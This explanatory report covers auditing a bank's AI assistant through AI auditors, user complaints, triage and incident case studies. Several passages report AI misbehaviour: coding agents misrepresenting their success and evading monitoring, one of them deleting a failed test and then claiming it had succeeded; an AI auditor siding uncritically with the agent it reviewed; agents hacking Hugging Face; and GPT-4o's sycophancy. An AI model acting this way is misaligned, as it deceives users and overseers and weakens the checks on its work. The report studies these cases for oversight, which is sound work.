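OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news article that appears to describe the same study, gives 98% as GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking. It also mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio can't be a fixed property of the auditor, because it depends on how common the misbehaviour is. For 100,000 records, a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give:

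| Share of records with misbehaviour | Real catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

The middle row may be fairly realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

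Alarms that are mostly false also occur outside software. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), police in Roseville looked at 1,427 incidents in which AI cameras had flagged a vehicle as stolen or used in a serious crime. The cameras were wrong in 71% of them, so an officer who trusts an alert will usually stop the wrong driver. The cameras could still be right about most vehicles, because nearly all the cars that pass aren't stolen or linked to a serious crime, and even a tiny error rate would produce many false alarms.

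Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. The estimates are less reliable when failures are rare. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor would flag 5% of conversations if the assistant never failed and about 5.9% if it failed 1% of the time. The bank's whole range of tolerable failure rates would therefore change the share of flagged conversations by less than one percentage point. The estimates are much more reliable for behaviour that occurs in 10% or 20% of cases.

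A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In the middle row of the table, a second auditor with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 4,900 to 245 and keep 1,921 of the 1,960 real catches, as long as the two auditors made their mistakes independently. But two AI models may well make the same mistakes. METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 records after a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically took the side of the agent whose record it was reading. A second copy of that model would probably do the same, so the bank should give the second check to a person or at least to a different model.

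## Collecting complaints and reports from users

The bank's random samples will usually miss a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, but about 60 customers would encounter it each quarter, and one of them might complain. User reports can therefore reveal rare faults cheaply, though only if customers notice them, find somewhere to report them and give enough detail for someone to investigate.

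### What each channel can reveal

The bank could collect reports through at least seven channels. The examples are invented.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A sudden change after an update | Customers who believe a wrong answer, and the reason for each rating |
| In-product bug reports | The exact answer and the version that produced it | People who gave up, can't log in or never use the assistant |
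| Support tickets | Consequences, such as an unexpected fee | Customers who don't connect the fee with the assistant's advice |
| Formal appeals | Wrong decisions, with documents from both sides | People who don't know that a system influenced the decision |
| Researcher disclosure and bug bounties | Security weaknesses, with steps to reproduce them | Most ordinary customers, and faults outside the programme's scope |
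| Public posts | Patterns that emerge when people compare experiences | People without an audience, and private matters such as debt |
| Complaints to regulators | Serious cases that the bank failed to settle | People who lack the time or don't know which regulator to contact |

Ratings, which some developers also use in training, are easy to give but hard to interpret. A thumbs down might mean that the answer was wrong, or that it was right but the customer disliked a fee it described.

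Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting faults, but Longpre and colleagues found that some accept only invited researchers and many exclude bias and misinformation. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three. A customer who was given the wrong fee would probably have to report it another way.

Most of these channels are also designed for users, but a fault can harm other people. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum's *Community-led AI Audits* gives the example of software that screens job applications. The user is a human resources officer, but a fault harms the applicants, who may never see the software. At the bank, a guarantor has promised to repay a loan if the borrower can't. If the assistant misinforms the borrower, the guarantor may lose money but have no conversation to rate. The bank therefore needs a public form, a phone number and a way to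 complain at a branch, none of which should require a login.

### Users as auditors

Users sometimes investigate a system together instead of complaining separately. Shen, DeVos and colleagues named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). They describe four stages, though not every case reaches all of them: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault.

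They argue that users' varied backgrounds help them recognise faults that auditors overlook. In one earlier case they cite, a team spent many months looking for racial and gender bias in software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

The best-known example began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's automatic preview cropped out the colleague. Other users then made tall images with Barack Obama at one end, Mitch McConnell at the other and white space between them. The preview seemed to favour McConnell even when they swapped the faces. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but it had not found this problem.

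A few striking pictures can't establish a pattern, so one user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. But in a test that small, software with no preference would often choose the lighter-skinned face anywhere from 40% to 60% of the time, so a mild bias could easily look like chance.

Twitter's own researchers then studied the problem much more extensively. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) confirmed systematic differences between demographic groups and identified a cause. The software scored each part of an image for how likely people were to look at it, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In a hypothetical image where one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the crop always centres on the first, so a tiny difference in scores can decide who appears in the preview.

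Yee and colleagues also concluded that fairness measures couldn't fully address the complaint, because users had no say in how Twitter cropped their pictures. They recommended removing the automatic cropping, which Twitter did in May 2021, eight months after Madland's post. Twitter later offered rewards to people who found other biases in the code.

For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 17,984 tweets about four cases, including the cropping dispute and complaints that Apple Card gave men higher credit limits than their wives. They categorised 1,800 tweets by hand and used software to classify the rest. Some tweets proposed explanations or supplied evidence, while others added context, spread the news or expressed anger. The researchers argue that spreading the news and expressing anger were especially important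 in getting companies and authorities to respond, so public attention may have mattered as much as the evidence.

Shen and colleagues chose four prominent cases, at least three of which led to some change, so the study can't show how often public complaints fail. The users may also be less "everyday" than the term suggests, since at least six of the cases the study lists began with researchers, artists or a programmer, who knew how to investigate a suspicion and probably had people to tell about it. The bank should search public posts for faults, but shouldn't judge a fault's severity by the number of posts about it.

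Companies have tried to organise user testing themselves. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine companies who had all involved users in testing AI products. Four had built feedback tools into the products. The practitioners mainly wanted to find problems their colleagues couldn't see, and several also used customers' own words to persuade managers to act.

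All 12 had trouble recruiting the right people, and six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing users. Interpreting the results was also difficult. In an audit, someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else may be the only one who recognises an insult or a mistranslation, whereas in ordinary data labelling a company might discard that person's answers. If 39 people who speak no Polish approve an answer and one Polish speaker objects, the bank should investigate the objection.

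Some of the obstacles came from the companies. Six practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and eight said companies would prioritise some users' problems over others', which one called "yelling power". The interviewees were a small group who already favoured involving users, so companies in general may be less receptive.

### Audits led by communities

People who don't know that a system affects them can't report its faults. Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, tries to reach them through charities and campaign groups. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) recommends user feedback and the experiences of affected communities as starting points for choosing a system to audit. On its *Latest News* page, the foundation announces a 2026 guide that builds on the first, with cases from four countries over nearly a decade.

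Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank seven methods, starting with the one that involves the community most:

1. **Experimental users:** real people follow a planned test and record the results.
2. **Crowdsourcing:** people donate records of their normal use.
3. **Ethnography:** researchers observe and interview people.
4. **Comparative output:** auditors compare a system's predictions with what happened, or with another system.
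5. **Sock puppets:** auditors create accounts that imitate different users.
6. **Scraping:** auditors send repeated queries and collect the results.
7. **Code audit:** auditors read the source code and any available data.

In Catalonia, Eticas used the third and fourth methods to audit RisCanvi, a tool that has estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending since 2009. Irídia, a civil rights group, helped find and interview prisoners and prison staff. The auditors also tested the tool's predictions with substitute data, because little official data was public. According to Desmarais (2024), they found "substantial deficiencies" in its reliability. They also learned from the interviews that prison workers didn't feel able to contradict RisCanvi's estimates, and that the people it affected most directly knew least about it. So an appeals office would have received few complaints from those prisoners,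 however badly the tool performed.

Another audit examined Azul, an insurance company's tool that estimated age, smoking status and body mass index from a person's face and used them to price life insurance. Cedown Jerez, a charity for people with Down's syndrome, recruited members who donated data for the tests. For a study of ride-hailing prices, Fundación Secretariado Gitano supplied locations of Roma settlements missing from official records. Eticas had not published that study as of January 2025.

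These are Eticas's accounts of its own work, and volunteers found through a charity may not represent everyone in the group. The bank could still pay members of a Polish community association to try ten loan questions each, then use any failures to decide what to test in its random sample.

### Easy forms and usable reports

A person who finds a fault has to describe it well enough for someone else to investigate. For their June 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and security agencies, as well as public databases of AI incidents.

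They found five recurring problems:

- **Finding the form:** many AI researchers didn't know that suitable reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- **Knowing what to report:** some systems accepted only security weaknesses and others only incidents, and their categories didn't match.
- **Giving useful details:** forms ranged from seven fields at OpenAI's security programme to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to a free-text box.
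- **Sharing reports:** eight of the 12 coordinated with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. Someone who found a fault in several companies' models usually had to report it several times.
- **Handling illegal material:** few systems warned people that sending evidence, such as an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse, could itself be a crime.

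The missing details matter because users can reach the same model by several routes. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know which model and version the user had, how the user accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product) and where the user was. At the bank, a complaint that "the assistant got my fee wrong" could come from a fault in the website, the phone app or last week's prompt.

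People who report faults want short forms, while the people who investigate them want complete ones. FLARE-AI eases this conflict by showing some questions only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. The form starts by asking whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the fault deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes to the last question, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the answers, but only six are compulsory. People can then send one report to several organisations.

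The consultation also led to smaller changes. The designers added an "unknown" option for people who couldn't identify the model, made contact details optional and put definitions beside technical terms. They replaced "policy violations" with "potential policy violations", because the original wording seemed to imply that the person reporting had done something wrong.

There is still little evidence that this design works. Security researchers tried early versions of the form using faults they had already found. The 49 experts came from companies, universities, public bodies and similar organisations, and didn't include a separate group of ordinary users. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates to future research.

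### A form for the bank's assistant

The bank has an advantage over a general reporting service because its software can fill in most of the technical details. This invented form opens from a button beside each answer and appears in the language of the conversation.

| Field | Who sees or fills it in | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? Choices include a wrong fee or date, another person's information, an action nobody requested, unfair treatment and "not sure" | Everyone, compulsory | To send the report to the right team |
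| Has this cost you money, or could it soon? | Everyone, compulsory, with "not sure" allowed | To find urgent cases |
| How much, and by what date? | Only people who answer yes | To prevent or repay a loss |
| Can you still see the other person's information? | Only people who report a leak | To stop the leak, with a warning not to copy the information into the form |
| What did you expect, and why? | Everyone, optional, in any language | To learn about a letter or an earlier answer that contradicts the assistant |
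| Add a file and say what it shows | Everyone, optional | To compare the answer with other evidence |
| May we read your conversation? Choices are this answer, the whole conversation or neither | Everyone, compulsory, with nothing selected in advance | To investigate with the customer's consent |
| How may we contact you, and in which language? | Everyone, optional | To ask questions and report the outcome |
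| Time, language, access route, and model and prompt versions | The software | To reproduce the fault |
| Documents retrieved and tool calls | The software, only with consent to read the conversation | To find the cause |

A customer with a simple complaint has to answer three questions on a form. After submitting it, the customer receives a reference number and a date by which to expect a reply.

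The consent question needs a short explanation beside it. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues say that people who give data to an audit should know what the auditors will collect, where and how long they will store it, how they will use it and who they will share it with. The bank might write: "Our complaints team and auditors will read the part you choose. We will delete their copy after 12 months and won't send it to our AI supplier without asking you." The bank has to keep that promise, including in its backups.

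If a customer refuses, the bank should still investigate by entering the same question into its test copy. The public version of the form replaces the conversation fields with a question about which letter, decision or payment affected the person. It also allows anonymous reports, which a form inside a customer's account can't really offer.

### How few reports a common fault can produce

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of the bank's 200,000 monthly conversations, or 1,600. If one in 500 of those leads to a report, the bank receives about three reports. One might be a support ticket about a fee, another a thumbs down and the third a complaint in Polish, so nobody may realise that they have the same cause.

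The result depends heavily on the reporting rate. The table assumes that customers decide independently whether to report. Its last column applies the zero-failure rule from the previous section, using the number of affected conversations that gives a 95% chance of at least one report.

| Share of affected conversations reported | Expected reports from 1,600 | Chance of no reports that month | Affected conversations that a month without reports can rule out |
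|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 32 | Almost none | More than about 150 |
| 1 in 500 | 3.2 | 4% | More than about 1,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.3 | 73% | More than about 15,000 |

If customers reported only one in 5,000 failures, a month without reports would be compatible with failures in 7.5% of conversations, far above the 1% tolerance. The absence of reports is reassuring only if the bank knows that customers would have reported failures. They may not do so because they don't realise an answer is wrong, don't expect a reply, or fear that complaining will hurt their loan application.

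The one-in-500 rate is an assumption, and the bank should measure its own. When it confirms a fault, it can search its stored conversations for every case of that fault and divide the number of reports by the number of cases. It should do this mainly for faults that audits found, because faults found through user reports each have at least one report and would make the reporting rate look too high.

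Even then, one fault gives only a rough estimate. Three reports from 1,600 affected conversations are consistent with a true reporting rate from about one in 180 to one in 2,600. The bank would need to combine results from several faults, while keeping obvious faults, such as an answer in the wrong language, separate from subtle ones, such as a plausible but incorrect fee.

Reporting rates can also differ between groups. Suppose the assistant fails in 800 Polish conversations and 980 others in a month, as in the earlier example. If Polish speakers report one failure in 800 and other customers report one in 200, the bank receives one Polish report and about five others. The failures in Polish would look like the smaller problem, although the failure rate in Polish is 40 times as high.

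### Testing the channel with planted complaints

The bank can check whether its complaint channels work by sending test complaints through them. Testers pose as invented customers and report faults whose details they already know. They should vary the language, channel and urgency, and include a vague complaint, one from a guarantor, and one about a leaked balance, sent late on a Friday. For each complaint, they record whether it reached the right team, how long that took and which details were lost. Complaints can also easily get lost between organisations, as happened when operators misrouted test calls to New York's 311 line.

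The staff who handle complaints shouldn't know which ones are fake, but one manager outside the team needs a full list of the fakes. That manager can stop anyone from reporting a fake leak to a regulator and remove the fake complaints from the bank's statistics.

If all 20 planted complaints arrive, the bank can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 14% of similar complaints. To get that figure below 5%, it needs to plant 59 and have them all arrive. If it plants only five in Polish and all five arrive, the same calculation gives a limit of about 45%, so the bank should plant more Polish complaints than would be proportional to its small number of Polish customers.

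Planted complaints test what happens after someone presses "send". To test the earlier steps, the bank can show ordinary customers a wrong answer and ask them to report it without help. The bank should include Polish speakers and people who rarely use apps, and record where each person gives up. It should also show some customers a wrong answer without telling them it is wrong, because customers who don't notice a mistake won't report it.

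## Tracing user reports to a technical fault

Customers can usually describe what went wrong but not why. If a customer says "The assistant has got worse", the cause might be a change in the model, the prompt, a document or the website, or nothing may have changed. The bank therefore starts with triage, sorting reports by type, severity and credibility to decide what to investigate first. It must then connect each symptom to a particular part of the system.

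### From complaint to cause

The work has seven steps:

1. Remove duplicates. A customer who clicks thumbs down, phones and then writes a letter has reported one event three times. Ten customers who got the same wrong fee are a different matter, so the team groups their reports but keeps the count.
2. Attach the version and platform. The form beside each answer records these automatically. For letters and phone calls, staff have to look up the conversation.
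3. Sort by symptom and severity. The team should label what the customer saw, such as "wrong fee" or "forgot what I said", because an early guess at the cause may be wrong.
4. Compare with the normal level. Some customers complain about fees every week.
5. Line up with the change log. The log needs to include routine infrastructure changes, experiments and the removal of old workarounds.
6. Reproduce the fault. The team uses the version, documents and settings that the customer had, and tries repeatedly. If a fault appears in 2% of attempts, it takes 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.
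7. Isolate the cause. In the test copy, the team undoes one suspected change at a time until the fault disappears.

The team should act on a single credible report of severe harm without waiting to count similar reports. If one customer says the assistant showed them a stranger's balance, and the bank's records contain a matching conversation, the team should disconnect the account tool and investigate that day, even if no other customer has ever reported this.

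The bank should also judge severity itself. Security researchers tend to exaggerate it, especially when a higher rating brings a bigger reward. Ordinary customers may understate it, for example by mentioning in passing that the assistant "had my old address" when the address belongs to somebody else.

For the last step, removing changes from the live set-up works better than adding them to a clean one. If a fault needs two changes together, undoing either one will make it disappear, but adding only one to a clean system won't produce it. Two separate faults with the same symptom are harder to tell apart, because undoing one leaves the other causing the symptom.

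### Working out whether anything has changed

Suppose customers send an average of 20 reports a week about wrong fees, and one week they send 35 (all the bank's figures are invented). If customers report independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so the jump is

(35 − 20) / √20 = 15 / 4.47 ≈ 3.4 standard deviations.

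Under this model, a count of 35 or more occurs by chance in about one week in 670. That justifies an investigation but doesn't prove there is a fault. A bank that tracked 30 symptoms, each normally reported about as often as this one, would get two or three false alarms a year.

Complaints also tend to arrive in clusters, which makes the counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts. The bank can check this by calculating the standard deviation of its past weekly counts. If it is 8 instead of 4.5, a week with 35 reports is only 1.9 standard deviations above average.

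A different calculation helps to find out whether a new version is responsible. Suppose 12 of the 400 complaints about the new version mention that the assistant forgot something the customer had said, compared with 6 of 1,600 about older versions. The ratio is

(12 / 400) / (6 / 1,600) = 3% / 0.375% = 8.

Drug-safety regulators compare side effects the same way. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 21, but even the low end would be worth investigating.

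Changes in usage can produce either signal without any new fault. If the number of conversations rises by half, the bank should expect 30 fee complaints a week, so 35 is less than one standard deviation above normal. Growth alone doesn't affect the ratio, which is calculated only from complaint counts. But the ratio can rise if the new version goes first to customers such as small businesses, whose longer conversations give the assistant more to forget. It can also rise if the new version fixes another problem, because that lowers the total number of complaints. If an old login problem had remained and added 400 complaints to the new version's total, the same 12 would have been 1.5% of 800, and the ratio would have been 4.

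Publicity has a similar effect. After a newspaper column about loan fees, customers may check answers they received months ago and complain all at once. If most customers had already moved to the new version by then, it would get most of the extra complaints. These complaints may still be true, but there are more of them because the column led more people to report the fault, not because the fault happens more often.

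The bank can test for both explanations. It should plot complaints by the date of the conversation instead of the date of the report, and divide them by the number of conversations on each version. A better test is to compare how often the symptom appears in randomly chosen conversations from before and after the change, for the same kinds of customer, because neither a newspaper column nor a shift in who complains can affect what those conversations contain.

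OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that counted a symptom directly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, but this didn't seem alarming.

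Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared different groups of responses. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. This led the company to a training reward designed for that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

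The ratio helped show where to look, but it was a poor measure of how far the habit had spread. During training, mentions of the creatures also rose in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. So a team that switches off the worst-affected feature should keep measuring the symptom everywhere else.

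### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic, 2025

The routing error of August 2025 was one of three bugs that degraded Claude's answers at about the same time. It began on 5 August and peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Those users had very different experiences, partly because the routing was "sticky". A user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An engineer who didn't know which platform each report came from could easily have mistaken the reports for contradictory opinions about the same product.

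On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. The model sometimes produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

A workaround from December 2024 had masked the third bug. Engineers had added it because the software occasionally dropped the most probable next word. In late August 2025, they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

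Anthropic had run benchmarks, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first, but none of this caught the problem. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with a change that day in how the company distributed traffic, because the change looked routine. The routing error was already 24 days old, so a search for faults introduced that week would have missed it. Staff would have found the traffic change if they had looked for anything that changed that day.

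User reports were more useful once they described something specific. For instance, reports about the Opus 3 model matched a compiler bug that engineers had already found in another model, Haiku 3.5, so the company reversed the change for Opus 3 as well. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution, which is sensible when a change is easy to undo and the fault is intermittent.

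### Investigating without reading everything

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The company has said it will build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

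The bank will face the same conflict, but it can do much of the investigation before anyone reads a private conversation. It can start with the customers who gave permission on the complaint form. Once the team knows what the fault looks like, software can search the remaining conversations and return only the number of matches for each version and language. If 300 answers quoted an expired fee, the team can learn that without seeing any customer's name. Engineers can then recreate the fault with an invented customer.

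This works less well for faults that are hard to describe to a search program, such as misleading advice in an unusual family situation. Customers who give permission may also differ from those who refuse, perhaps because people with serious debts are more reluctant to share their conversations. For a severe fault, the bank needs an emergency procedure that lets a named person open specific records, with a log of who read what and why.

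### Three product changes at Anthropic, 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes, each of which affected different users at different times:

| Change | In effect | Why it looked safe | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | In tests, answers were slightly worse but much faster | Users said the product felt less intelligent |
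| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | It passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | A bug kept clearing the reasoning on every turn |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of tests found no decline | A broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic had deliberately traded some reasoning for speed by lowering the default setting, because some users had complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. When the new complaints arrived, the company made the setting more visible, but most users left it on the lower default. Anthropic then reversed the change because users said they would rather have better answers and choose speed for simple tasks.

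While a bug kept clearing Claude's reasoning, some users noticed forgetfulness and others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused both problems, because each clearing also forced the system to reprocess text that it would normally have stored. The complaints seemed unrelated, so a triage team that sorts by symptom would have separated them. It therefore helps to compare start dates and versions across groups of complaints before assigning them to different investigators.

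Even then, finding and confirming the cause took over a week, partly because some staff weren't using the same version as the public. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence that an AI reviewer would have caught the bug in time.

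The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Engineers looked for its effect by removing lines from the prompt one by one and running a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models' scores fell.

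The original tests had missed the problem because they covered too little. The bank's product team could make the same mistake if it told its assistant to give shorter answers and tested the change only on simple questions about interest rates. The team would then miss that the assistant leaves out the conditions on early repayment. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to release changes more gradually if they might make the model less capable.

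### When approval hid the fault: OpenAI, 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, a fault that many users seemed to like. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but the company didn't isolate how much the ratings contributed.

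Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in A/B tests and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, with favourable results. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and launched the model.

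By Sunday 27 April, it was clear this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

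The A/B tests were poor evidence partly because they measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings will produce a more agreeable model, which will also look better in tests that use the same ratings. The company needed a separate measure of what it wanted, as in the case of the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of health.

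User feedback therefore had opposite effects at the two companies. Anthropic's users described particular failures, often with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce them. OpenAI combined its users' ratings into an average, which didn't show why people liked an answer or that some popular answers were harmful. The type of fault also mattered, because people dislike an assistant that forgets what they said but may enjoy one that praises a bad idea. After the launch, user feedback helped alert OpenAI to the problem.

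An average can also hide faults that people dislike. If the bank's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% and every customer who gets a wrong answer clicks thumbs down, approval falls by at most one percentage point. In practice, customers who are wrongly told that early repayment is free may well click thumbs up. The bank can use individual ratings to choose conversations to read, but it shouldn't treat a high average as evidence that the answers are correct. When a loan specialist says something seems off, the bank should ask for examples and turn them into a test before the launch.

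### Machine-written reports

Counting reports works best when each one comes from a different person who noticed something. AI tools have undermined that assumption, most visibly in software security. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, has a detailed public record. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the strain in *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog.

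The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. The scheme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Some reports written with AI described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and the volunteers and staff who checked them could lose hours on each.

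The project first tried to discourage these reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a question about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

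In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg reported that the number of submissions had doubled since 2025 but that 15% to 16% were now real vulnerabilities. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. Ending the rewards may have helped, but better AI tools probably did too, since people from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by October every report involved AI to some extent and invented ones had practically disappeared. A rule against AI-written reports would have rejected every report of a real vulnerability too.

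Google, by contrast, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the reward scheme for its open-source software on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google was still offering money and curl wasn't, which may explain some of the difference in their experiences, though the two programmes also cover different software and may judge reports differently.

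Accurate reports can be more work than false ones. Curl received three or four a week in September 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 reported about ten a day for several days that month. Each takes hours or even days to assess. At four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full-time.

AI tools now often supply working steps to reproduce a fault, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report. They are much worse at judging whether the fault matters. Many reports describe combinations of settings that no real user would choose. When curl joined a scanning programme run by Anthropic, it received 45 findings at once. In an email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg counted five confirmed vulnerabilities among them so far, and almost all the rest were ordinary bugs.

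The curl team responded by taking no vulnerability reports in July 2026, which Stenberg, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. The drawback is that attackers can also read about the weaknesses before they are fixed. Public labels show which reports still need an assessment and which the team considers harmless, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites people to challenge those decisions.

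Reports have kept arriving in large numbers despite these measures. In early December, the team put off another 25 findings from Anthropic until after its next release, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026.

The companies that run reward schemes are trying to filter reports instead. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how HackerOne, which hosts curl's private reports, has introduced AI tools to check submissions. Its competitor Bugcrowd argues in *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* against rejecting everything written with AI, because detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best researchers use AI. Bugcrowd is also defending its own business, but curl's experience supports the point.

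The bank can't close its complaints desk for a month or publish its customers' problems. But it has an advantage over curl, because it can often check a complaint by looking up the conversation and comparing the answer with the fee schedule. The style of the letter hardly matters, and a customer with poor English or little confidence may have good reason to let a chatbot write it. The bank shouldn't demand that a borrower provide steps to reproduce a fault, though it could reasonably ask a security researcher for them.

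Machine-written reports can still distort the counts. Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicates, which appear because several people run the same tools on the same code. At the bank, a claims company might use AI to search its clients' loan papers and send a batch of complaints in one afternoon. If 15 of the week's 35 complaints about fees came from that company, the other 20 would be a normal number for a week. All 15 might be correct, so the bank should investigate each one but leave the batch out when it compares the week's count with the normal level.

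## Fixing, retesting and reporting what was found

Once the bank has traced complaints to a real fault, someone has to write it up as a finding. The product team needs to know what to repair, a manager has to decide how urgent it is, and the auditors need something to test the repair against.

### Writing the finding

In this invented case, the assistant told a customer in Polish that repaying a loan early would cost 1% of the balance. The fee was 1.5%, and the customer complained when the bill arrived. Auditors then reviewed 60 randomly chosen Polish conversations and found a wrong fee in 12 of them.

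| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The assistant states the fee in the schedule in force that day, with at most 1% of conversations wrong in each language |
| Evidence | One complaint, 12 failures in 60 random Polish conversations, and the documents retrieved for each |
| Affected version | Every version since 2 March, on the website and in the app |
| Severity | High: customers can lose money, though the bank can repay them |
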